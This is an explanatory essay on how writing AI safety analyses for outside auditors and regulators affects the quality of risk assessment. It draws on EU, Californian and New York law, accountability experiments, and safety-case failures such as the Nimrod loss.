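# How writing safety analyses for auditors shapes the quality of AI risk assessment

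## What is a safety analysis written for an auditor, and who asks for one?

In artificial intelligence, a safety analysis is a developer's written account of the harm a model could do, how likely that harm is, and how sure anyone can be of those conclusions. It reports the findings of a risk assessment, which is the work of investigating these questions. Companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, usually write a safety analysis when they release a major model.

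The company's managers use the safety analysis to decide whether to release the model, and with which safeguards. Regulators, hired examiners and members of the public use it as evidence when they judge whether the company looked hard enough for danger and whether the danger is small enough to accept. "Auditor" here means any outside person or body, including a government office, with standing to accept, question or reject a developer's safety claims.

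When test results are clearly good, one text can easily inform a manager's release decision and make the company's case to a regulator. This is harder when results are mixed, because the manager needs the worst plausible interpretation, while the company benefits from showing the regulator the most favorable one it can defend.

### How an expected reader can change the work

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new AI model could help someone build a biological weapon. Staff begin with a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, by what route, and at which point the AI model would help. The expected reader already matters at this stage. Analysts who expect a biologist to ask about a missing route have a reason to include it, while those who expect an official with a checklist have a reason to cover only what is on it.

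Staff then test the model. They may give it exam questions, set it planning tasks, or run a human uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without the model's help. The results depend heavily on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities. If they use weak prompts or leave out tools, they will see less than the model can do, a fault that evaluators call under-elicitation. Someone reading the written analysis can't tell a poor result caused by weak testing from one that shows the model lacks the ability.

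An analyst then has to interpret the scores. Suppose the model beats trained biologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. It might be able to guide a novice through the real work, or written tests might just be easier than laboratory work. The analyst has to put this result into words, knowing who will read them, and has wide discretion in choosing them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which describes such a process in unusual detail, accepts estimates ranging from a single word such as "moderate" to a percentage range paired with a sum in euros.

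Interpretation leads to a determination, the developer's formal finding on whether the model has reached a capability threshold. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers potentially expensive duties. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that when Anthropic began relying less on thresholds and more on risk reports in February 2026, it cited its own incentive not to declare that thresholds had been reached.

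The writers prepare the document for outsiders only at this stage, and they decide what to leave out. Some cuts are legitimate, since a full account of how a model helps with weapons would itself help with weapons. The European Code lets developers deliver their report at the moment of release, so the model may already be on sale when the outside reader opens the report. That reader's objections can force a correction or improve the next analysis. Unless the developer let outside testers in beforehand, the reader can have affected the original work only through what the writers expected the reader to notice.

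### Five kinds of document

Developers and regulators use several names for these documents, sometimes loosely. The important differences are who writes the document, who reads it and what conclusion the writer has to reach.

| Document | Author | Readers | Required conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer | Users, and companies that build on the model | None. It gives uses, test results and limits in a short standard form |
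| System card | Developer | Customers, researchers, the public, regulators | None on whether the risk is acceptable. It covers capability tests, safety tests and safeguards at length |
| Safety case | Developer | A reviewer, then a board or regulator with a decision to make | The system is safe enough for a stated use |
| Risk report | Developer | The public, staff, sometimes the board or an outside reviewer | How large the risk is and why, even if the answer is "too large" |
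| Audit report | Outside auditor | Board and executives, sometimes regulators, with a summary for the public | Whether the developer's claims hold and its practices meet a standard |

The safety case, which comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, has the strictest form. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it would work for the most capable AI systems. A safety case has four parts: an objective, an argument that the system meets the objective, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which all this holds. In the paper's sketch, the objective is a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the system causes an event that kills a thousand or more people. The argument is that the model cannot do such harm, and the evidence is test reports. The scope allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt and equip the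 model; once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument is convincing. A list of good practices the developer followed would not qualify, because it doesn't show that those practices were enough.

A risk report doesn't have to meet that burden of proof. Williams and Freund write that in Anthropic's version, the company estimates the overall risk and the marginal risk (the part it adds to what other developers already create) and explains why it went ahead. A system card may contain the same threat models and test results without combining them into an overall assessment of risk.

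Only the audit report has an outside author. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" narrowly, to mean an examination by independent experts with deep access to non-public information. They verify specific claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluate systems and practices against a standard. An audit therefore goes further than external review, in which an outside body criticises an analysis the developer wrote. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

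### What the law requires, and for whom

Three legal texts now shape most of this writing: one European, one Californian and one from New York.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice gives providers one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and even following it fully does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied since August 2, 2025, with enforcement by the Commission starting on August 2, 2026.

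A signatory must write a Framework and a Model Report. The Framework is a standing policy on how the signatory assesses risk and what risk it counts as acceptable. The Model Report covers a particular model and goes to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising such models. According to the chapter's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the developer must justify in the report, in detail, why the risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed. It must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the reader can form an independent view. It must also include reports from outside evaluators or justify having used none.

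The AI Office receives all this without redactions, unless national security law requires them. If the Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it immediately provides an interim version with the justification. Developers must normally update the reports for their most capable models every six months. The public gets summarised reports, which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes as second best to full transparency but still a significant improvement on current practice.

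A signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so in every report on a released model it must argue that they are. This makes the Model Report much like a safety case.

California's SB 53 contains no such rule. The National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2026, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage.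 Before or at each release, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card or model card with this information satisfies the requirement.

The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a separate, confidential summary of risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it picks. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. It also makes the developer's own framework enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which gives developers a reason to promise little in it.

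New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also accepts a system card in place of a separate transparency report. Its wording is a little firmer in places, requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, where California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. New York must also agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later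 ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires an auditor in the strict sense. Its act of July 6, 2026 obliges large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty does not begin until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

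One can reasonably argue for laws that require disclosure and little else. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But disclosures need competent readers, and the offices that will read them are new. New York's office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Two months later, the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

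### What makes a risk assessment good

A developer can meet all these duties with a poor assessment. Five tests help tell a good assessment from a poor one.

- It covers the real hazards. An analysis of cyberattacks that checks whether the model can write malicious code, and never whether it can carry out an intrusion unaided, has probably missed the larger danger.
- Its confidence fits its evidence. Twenty failed attempts to get dangerous help support "we found none in twenty attempts"; they do not support "the model cannot help".
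- Bad results would change its conclusion. If the authors would have explained away a score of 90 as easily as they welcomed a score of 10, there was no point in running the test.
- It states its doubts. The authors admit, for instance, that testers had the final model for two days and might have got further in two weeks.
- It affects decisions. Managers postpone a release or add a safeguard because of something the assessors found.

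The European Code has provisions relevant to all five. It requires risk scenarios, a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, the conditions under which the justification would fail, an explanation of uncertainties, and a decision that depends on the result. A developer could still write something under each heading without passing the corresponding test. Outsiders can also apply some tests more easily than others. Any reader can see whether a report includes doubts, but only people inside the company know whether a worse score would have changed the conclusion, or whether managers had already set the release date.

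### Sharpening and reassurance

There are two rival accounts of what an expected auditor does to the quality of the work.

The sharpening hypothesis is that people reason more carefully when they know a critical stranger will examine their reasoning. They write down assumptions they would otherwise have left unstated, and find some of the flaws themselves. Buhl and colleagues make this claim for safety cases, saying that an explicit argument lets developers and third parties spot weaknesses in a risk assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that anticipating independent review may lead companies to invest in stronger safeguards earlier. They can cite safety problems that British and American government testers found before release and developers then fixed. These examples are good evidence for outside testing, but little evidence on whether the developers' own analysis improved because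 someone was going to read it.

According to the reassurance hypothesis, the people writing a safety analysis know which conclusion will let the company proceed, and when they expect an audit, they put their effort into defending that conclusion. This produces false assurance, meaning confidence in safety that the underlying work does not justify. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics have said the same of safety cases in other industries, because an adequate case is very hard to write and just as hard to review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Brundage and colleagues support audits, but warn of internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early, and of audits becoming a checkbox exercise.

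Both accounts could be true of the same document, with more careful testing in one chapter and a more slanted determination in the next. But they predict different things. If sharpening dominates, analyses written for a demanding reader should identify more hazards than private ones, and some should end in a less comfortable conclusion or a changed release. If reassurance dominates, the documents should become longer and better organised without their conclusions changing.

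## Does having to justify a judgement make people judge better?

Having to justify a judgement makes people judge better only under fairly narrow conditions. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify one's beliefs or actions to someone else "accountability", and have studied its effects in hundreds of experiments. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews this research to work out when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. It concludes that people think more self-critically when they learn about the reader before forming a view and don't know the reader's own opinion. It also helps if people expect the reader to be well informed, and to care about accuracy and about how they reached their judgement.

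A writer who has not formed a view has nothing to defend yet, and a writer who doesn't know the reader's opinion can't simply adopt it. A well-informed reader who wants the right answer may notice a weak argument, and a reader who asks about method gives the writer a reason to check each step. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that people also need to respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability don't produce self-critical thinking.

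### Three responses to an expected reader

Tetlock's explanation is that people avoid mental effort when they can. If they know what the reader thinks and have no position to protect, the easiest response is to agree. This conformity can be sincere, since people sometimes drift towards an audience's view without noticing. If they don't know what the reader thinks, they can't take that shortcut, so they try to imagine objections and answer them in advance, a kind of forethought Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism". If they have already committed themselves, changing their minds would look weak, so they search for reasons why they were right, a defence he calls "defensive bolstering".

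In 1983, Tetlock published early evidence that people judge better when they know beforehand that they will have to justify their judgement. Participants read the evidence in a criminal case and then judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who didn't expect to explain their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first, while those who knew from the start that they would have to explain it did not. Participants who learned of the requirement only after reading the evidence showed the same bias as those who were never told to expect it.

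Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested all three responses in one experiment. Their 325 participants gave their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. The researchers told some participants that their answers were anonymous, and told the rest that they would justify their views to another participant in a taped conversation. They described this other participant as a liberal or a conservative, or gave no description. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, while others stated a position first.

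Trained scorers then rated the written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means the writer saw only one side of the issue, and a 3 means the writer acknowledged competing considerations. To score higher, the writer has to relate those considerations to each other.

| Expected conversation partner | Average score, thoughts first | Average score, position first |
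|---|---|---|
| Nobody (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting a conversation with someone whose views they didn't know made people's thinking more complex if they wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and less complex if they stated the position first. Anonymous participants scored about the same in either order, so commitment alone did no measurable harm. Everyone who expected a conversation knew about it before stating a position, but those who stated one first still became defensive.

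Participants who knew their partner's politics shifted their opinions toward their partner's if they wrote down their thoughts first. On a 7-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, those expecting a liberal averaged 5.49 and those expecting a conservative averaged 4.37, compared with 4.80 for anonymous participants who also wrote their thoughts first. People who stated a position straight away did not shift. The researchers inferred that the others had used the time to consider the issue from their partner's point of view.

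The effects are modest and the measure is indirect. Even the best group averaged only about 2 out of 7, and nobody can mark an opinion on capital punishment right or wrong, so a more complex answer wasn't necessarily more accurate. Thinking harder can also mislead people. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites experiments in which accountability made people easier to distract with barely relevant information and more receptive to plausible but wrong arguments.

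Having to defend a decision can also affect how people spend money. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock and colleagues describe, decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. This suggests that a tougher auditor may not be enough to make people judge better.

### Justifying the method or answering for the result

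People under process accountability have to justify how they reached a judgement, whether or not it turns out to be right, while people under outcome accountability answer only for whether it was right. The people who write AI safety analyses mostly face process accountability, because the catastrophes they assess are rare and a reader can evaluate their method long before anyone can check their forecast.

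In laboratory studies, process accountability long appeared to work better than outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which it made people less likely to persist with losing investments. It also improved their calibration: the probabilities they stated came closer to how often the events happened. But this advantage seems to depend on the task. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports it in relatively simple tasks, where people can weigh each clue separately, and not in more complex ones, where they have to read clues in combination. Assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon looks more like the complex kind.

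In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen found no benefit from justification in either a simple or a complex task. Participants learned to estimate how toxic a drawn bug was from its legs, antennae, wings and spots. In 20 of 250 practice rounds, one group had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. In the complex version, with 144 participants, this group's average error on new bugs was 6.2 points on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.5 for people who explained nothing. In the simple version, with 110 participants, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. The statistical analysis favoured no effect over a real difference. Having to explain an estimate made people less confident in it. However, all participants earned money for accuracy and received constant feedback during training,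 which left less room for accountability to improve their performance.

The largest of these studies favours outcome accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 volunteers through a ten-month forecasting tournament. The volunteers estimated probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All of them received the same forecasting training. The researchers then split them at random into three groups and told each group whether it would be judged on accuracy, on the quality of its reasoning and effort, or on both equally.

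The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the group judged on process scored 0.33, and the group judged on both scored 0.30. The gap between groups was smaller in individual forecasters' scores. It was close to zero on early questions and grew later in the tournament, which suggests that people judged on results learned more from them.

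In a separate comparison, forecasters with no accountability scored worse (0.41) than a group judged on accuracy (0.28). This is not strong evidence that some accountability is better than none, because the forecasters without it also received no feedback, and the researchers say the groups were not well matched.

The forecasters also wrote explanations, which other trained forecasters read. Explanations by people judged on process persuaded a reader to change a forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for people judged on accuracy. But the people judged on process made less accurate forecasts, so a reader who chose between the groups by how persuasively they wrote would have chosen the less accurate one. Explanations from both groups still helped readers, since 85% of the changes readers made improved their forecasts, whichever group had written the explanation.

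A regulator can't just copy the tournament, because forecasters saw questions resolve several times a month, whereas an AI developer may never learn whether its estimate of a catastrophic risk was right. People also game outcome measures. Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, shifted the timing of shipments to produce a steady rise. They warn that process accountability can also degrade, with staff making a ritual show of rigour to keep outside critics from asking questions.

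### What happens when the people who must justify themselves are professionals?

Several researchers have run such experiments on financial auditors, who check company accounts. The auditors in these experiments have to justify their judgements to someone else, so their position is more like that of an AI developer's analyst than an AI auditor's.

Kim and Trotman (2015), in *The comparative effect of process and outcome accountability in enhancing professional scepticism*, asked auditors to justify either their final judgement or the process behind it. Those who had to justify the process were more sceptical, and novices improved more than experienced staff. This matches the older laboratory findings, although more sceptical auditors are not necessarily more accurate. The effect may also be smaller for the people who sign off an AI developer's risk assessment, since they are unlikely to be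 novices.

Senior auditors responded less in another experiment. In *Who's Watching*, 47 senior auditors and partners from one of the largest accounting firms judged whether a company was likely to stay in business. Some expected an internal review, some worked under a joint audit, in which two firms share responsibility, and the rest expected no review. The groups did not differ in how they reached their judgements, but the joint audit group came to the least sceptical conclusions. With only about 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

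An auditor's immediate superior may influence their judgement more than a distant reader does. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked audit supervisors to evaluate staff who had investigated something suspicious. The staff behaved identically in every version, but supervisors gave lower ratings when the investigation found no error in the accounts. Consulting the supervisor beforehand raised the ratings but did not remove the penalty. Auditors in the field expected this penalty. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) replicated the finding but failed in their attempt to reduce the penalty.

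Rewarding staff for such investigations isn't a reliable remedy either. NC State University's *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors* (2021) describes tests of rewards for "costly skepticism", meaning reasonable enquiries that take time or money and find nothing wrong. Across three experiments, the first with 112 practising auditors, rewards made people more likely to pursue warning signs in some circumstances and backfired in others. An AI analyst who asks for two more weeks of testing and then finds nothing has also used time on a reasonable enquiry. If managers hold that against the analyst, colleagues will notice, even if the regulator would have wanted the extra testing.

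### A developer with a release date and a published standard

Suppose a developer has set a release date of June 1. In May, its staff write their Model Report for the EU's AI Office, whose requirements anyone can read in the Code of Practice. This situation meets some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions better than others.

The writers have known about the AI Office all along, but they are writing after the company has committed to a release date. The 1989 experiment suggests that expecting a reader makes people think worse once they have committed themselves. Since release depends on finding the risks acceptable, the company has assumed the report's conclusion by setting a date. Still, it has committed to a plan, not to a belief about danger, and the analysts may have had no part in choosing the date. Staff who designed the threat models and tests in January, before anyone had set a date,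 could have benefited from expecting a critical reader.

The condition that writers not know the reader's opinion mostly fails as well. They know from the Code and the developer's own Framework which conclusion they need and which headings they must fill. They don't know whether officials will find the evidence convincing for this particular model, and that uncertainty may still prompt some forethought. A standard template could reduce that forethought further. Dalla Via, Perego and van Rinsum found in *How accountability type influences information search processes and decision quality* (2018) that people under process accountability searched less for information when given a ready-made chain of causes and effects. A threat model that staff copy from the previous report might have the same effect.

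Whether the writers expect a well-informed reader depends on whom they have in mind. The AI Office has few specialists, and they will usually know far less about the model than the developer's staff. Academics and researchers at rival companies may know enough to ask harder questions, but they see only the public summary.

In theory that condition is met, because the AI Office has good reason to want an accurate estimate. But the writers also answer to executives, who may want to keep the release date. *Coping with accountability cross-pressures* (Green, Visser and Tetlock, 2000) examines how people respond when they must answer to audiences that disagree. Some responses take a lot of thought, such as working out a complex compromise, while others avoid the decision by delaying it or passing it to someone else. A report that describes a worrying result in detail and then leaves its meaning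 to "further research" could result from either careful thought or avoidance.

The condition most clearly met is that the reader cares about how the writers reached their judgement, since the Code asks for the reasoning as well as the conclusion. But Patil and colleagues note that participants in most laboratory studies didn't know what the evaluator counted as a good procedure, so they had to find one they could defend to almost anyone. When an organisation has spelled out the procedure, people may simply follow it, even if it is flawed. Publishing the criteria may therefore remove much of what made process accountability work in the laboratory.

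Overall, the experiments suggest that conformity and defence are more likely than forethought in the May report, with more hope of forethought in the January planning. Conformity would probably affect the report's structure and wording most. Defence would affect how the writers interpret ambiguous results, adding to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

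### From the laboratory to the company

None of these studies involved AI developers, so the effect on them could be stronger or weaker. The participants in the 1989 experiment had a few minutes to think about political opinions and risked at most an awkward conversation. An AI company's staff work in teams for months, with sales and legal penalties at stake. A team may include someone who disagrees with a judgement, but that person may face consequences for saying so.

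Results change when researchers study people at work. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had staff from several advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or what the people they answered to would find acceptable. This setting is closer to a company writing a risk assessment than a student listing thoughts on the death penalty is, although an advertising meeting has no regulator who is entitled to the truth.

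People may also become committed to a project the longer they work on it, even without a release date. According to *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time*, process accountability encourages people to look for information more fairly, but this benefit fades because the time they spend searching commits them to the project. Six months of safety testing might make a team more attached to releasing the model, even if every test was well designed.

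The tone of the request could matter too. Patil and colleagues note that "help us to understand why you see things as you do" sends a different signal from "justify your views", and that researchers have barely begun to measure the effects of such differences. AI developers also write for the same regulators repeatedly, so by the fifth report they will find it much easier to predict views they could only guess at in the first.

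## What does the record of safety cases in other industries show?

Writing a safety case has helped some companies find hazards they had overlooked, while other organisations have learned almost nothing from it. Nobody has measured how often each happens. Still, engineers in nuclear power, oil, rail and defence have decades of experience with the task AI developers now face, which is to use one document both to find hazards and to persuade an official that they are under control.

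### Why Britain adopted safety cases offshore

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, Britain first made safety cases mandatory in 1984, in regulations on major industrial accident hazards. The offshore oil industry adopted them after the disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, where escaping gas exploded on July 6, 1988, and the explosions and fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that companies submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator.

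Wilkinson, who worked on the new system at Britain's national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explains in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* why fixed rules alone would not have been enough. Rules could never have kept up with changes in technology, he writes, and would have held back new designs, including safer ones. Platforms also differ a great deal. Some float, some stand on steel legs, and even two that look alike usually have different equipment. Rules detailed enough to protect the crew on one platform could easily miss the main hazard on another.

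Each operator therefore had to identify the hazards on its own installation and explain how it controlled them, and officials would challenge the explanation. The podcast The Safety of Work describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the company, which has to convince the regulator because the regulator can't itself control safety. Cullen recommended using fixed rules alongside this approach.

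AI regulators are in a similar position, since the technology changes quickly and developers understand it better than officials do. But the arrangement only works if companies use that knowledge to look for hazards.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official investigation and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a careful one would have prevented the crash. His team had no statutory powers and worked from Ministry of Defence premises with some of the ministry's staff. In *Normalisation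 of Deviance*, Pennington nevertheless has no doubts about the review's independence, because of its conclusions and because it named the people at fault.

Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, collected in a compartment low in the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct. The compartment had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew couldn't reach it. Engineers had created the danger in three steps, fitting one hot-air duct in about 1969, another in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s caused little alarm. In November 2004, during work on the safety case, the newer duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks that should have been a "wake up call".

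Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team, BAE's customer, carried out the last. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost at £400,000. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case. Very few of them knew it existed, Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry.

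Many of those involved understandably assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But that record was weak evidence about this particular hazard, since fuel could easily go decades without touching hot metal. The aircraft were also ageing, and the air force had been flying them harder since the late 1990s.

The assumption that the aircraft was safe also took away the reason for doing the work well, because the writers could only confirm it. Haddon-Cave says the job became essentially a paperwork exercise. The writers were writing about aircraft already in service, so they were in much the same position as the participants in Tetlock's 1989 experiment who stated a view before they wrote down their thoughts.

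BAE's engineers had recorded the fatal hazard, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, as Hazard H73, but they never assessed it properly. BAE left 40% of all hazards "Open" (unresolved) and 30% "Unclassified" (not rated for seriousness), and H73 was both. For many of these hazards, the engineers only vaguely recommended further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained open. Haddon-Cave says in the speech that officials signed off the supposedly complete safety case during a PowerPoint session. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and hadn't read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone with an inadequate briefing to the critical meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. QinetiQ then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

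The project team still had to deal with the hazards BAE had left open. It classified H73 as "Tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave calls flawed and unrealistic.

The engineers had found the hazard, but three organisations then failed to assess it. Anyone who read BAE's reports could have seen that nobody had properly examined the fire risk. But people who knew QinetiQ had signed off would assume an independent company had checked the work, and have less reason to check it themselves. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by naming a risk in a system card, recommending further research and releasing the model anyway.

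The safety case's share of the blame is harder to judge. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so. Haddon-Cave agrees that the safety case gave people a false sense of security, but he counts it as one of seven factors, alongside poor design, heavier use and upheaval at the ministry. One large department there was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Staff under that pressure might have done an equally careless hazard analysis whatever it was called. The safety case did add one danger of its own, because people who might have worried about fuel near hot pipes could believe that experts had already dealt with it.

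### Did other safety cases have the same faults?

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Writers gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment produced very long documents, partly to justify their invoices. At some firms, secretaries did the writing. Auditors looked at the process and neglected the substance. Writers also tended to argue that the equipment was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe.

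Cullen had heard many of the same complaints when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision in London, which killed 31 people. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Another said that using outside consultants to write safety cases was completely ineffective. Senior executives had been surprised by how much their own employees could contribute. About a decade after his Piper Alpha inquiry brought safety cases to the offshore industry, Cullen heard that railway companies treated them as a regulatory chore.

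Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, has described several ways in which safety cases go wrong, and Haddon-Cave recommends his list. One is the "apologetic safety case", whose writers explain away a fault because fixing it would require an expensive or politically awkward redesign. An AI company that gets a worrying test result two weeks before a release would face the same temptation. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that staff who see their task as producing a document are likely to write it after the fact and fall into confirmation bias, and that nobody will use the document once it is finished.

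Despite all this, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable and recommends keeping them. He wants the armed forces to write short ones themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He would also rename them "risk cases", so that writers focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid would change the central claim from "the system is safe" to "the risks are controlled". AI developers have a similar choice between arguing that a model is safe and reporting how risky it is.

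These changes would put more knowledgeable people in charge of the writing. They would do less about a reviewer who signs without reading.

### Leveson's critique and Wilkinson's reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages these faults. If she is right, better management alone may not fix them. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses "safety case" narrowly, to mean an argument for why a system is safe. Wilkinson's paper of the same title is a reply. Americans were then debating whether to adopt safety cases offshore after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Wilkinson helped develop the British system and was the principal architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so he is not neutral, but he knows from the inside how both work.

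Leveson's main objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they usually find some, because even dangerous systems work well most of the time. For example, an engineer who wants to show that a fuel pipe is safe might count the flights on which nothing leaked. Even an honest and competent engineer is likely to miss the hazard this way. Asking how the pipe could start a fire is more likely to reveal it, because the engineer then has to work out where a leak would run and what it would touch.

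In *NYTimes* (2014), a message to a mailing list for system safety engineers, Leveson suggests that regulators could avoid confirmation bias in safety cases by requiring a specific process. The company would then follow that process, and wouldn't get to choose which information to provide or whether to consider negative evidence. Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem for safety cases. But he argues that it is just as difficult to show that something is safe using rules, because a regulator who issues them is in effect saying that anyone who follows them will be safe.

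Both have a point. Making a test mandatory has the advantage that a company can't leave it out, as it could if it chose its own evidence. But staff can still interpret an ambiguous result favourably, and the people who wrote the rules may have overlooked a hazard. Rules can also build in a bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, by another contributor to the mailing list, gives the example of an international standard with weak requirements for software that a company wants to reuse because it is "proven in use". People reasoned similarly when they thought the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

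The objection is more serious if reviewers have the same bias as the writers. A reviewer receives the argument after someone else has decided what it covers, and could check every claim in it without noticing a missing hazard. The railway auditors in Cullen's inquiry had a similar problem, because they checked companies against safety cases that the regulator had already accepted. Wilkinson answers that this is why the British and Australian offshore systems rely so heavily on the regulator to challenge safety cases rigorously.

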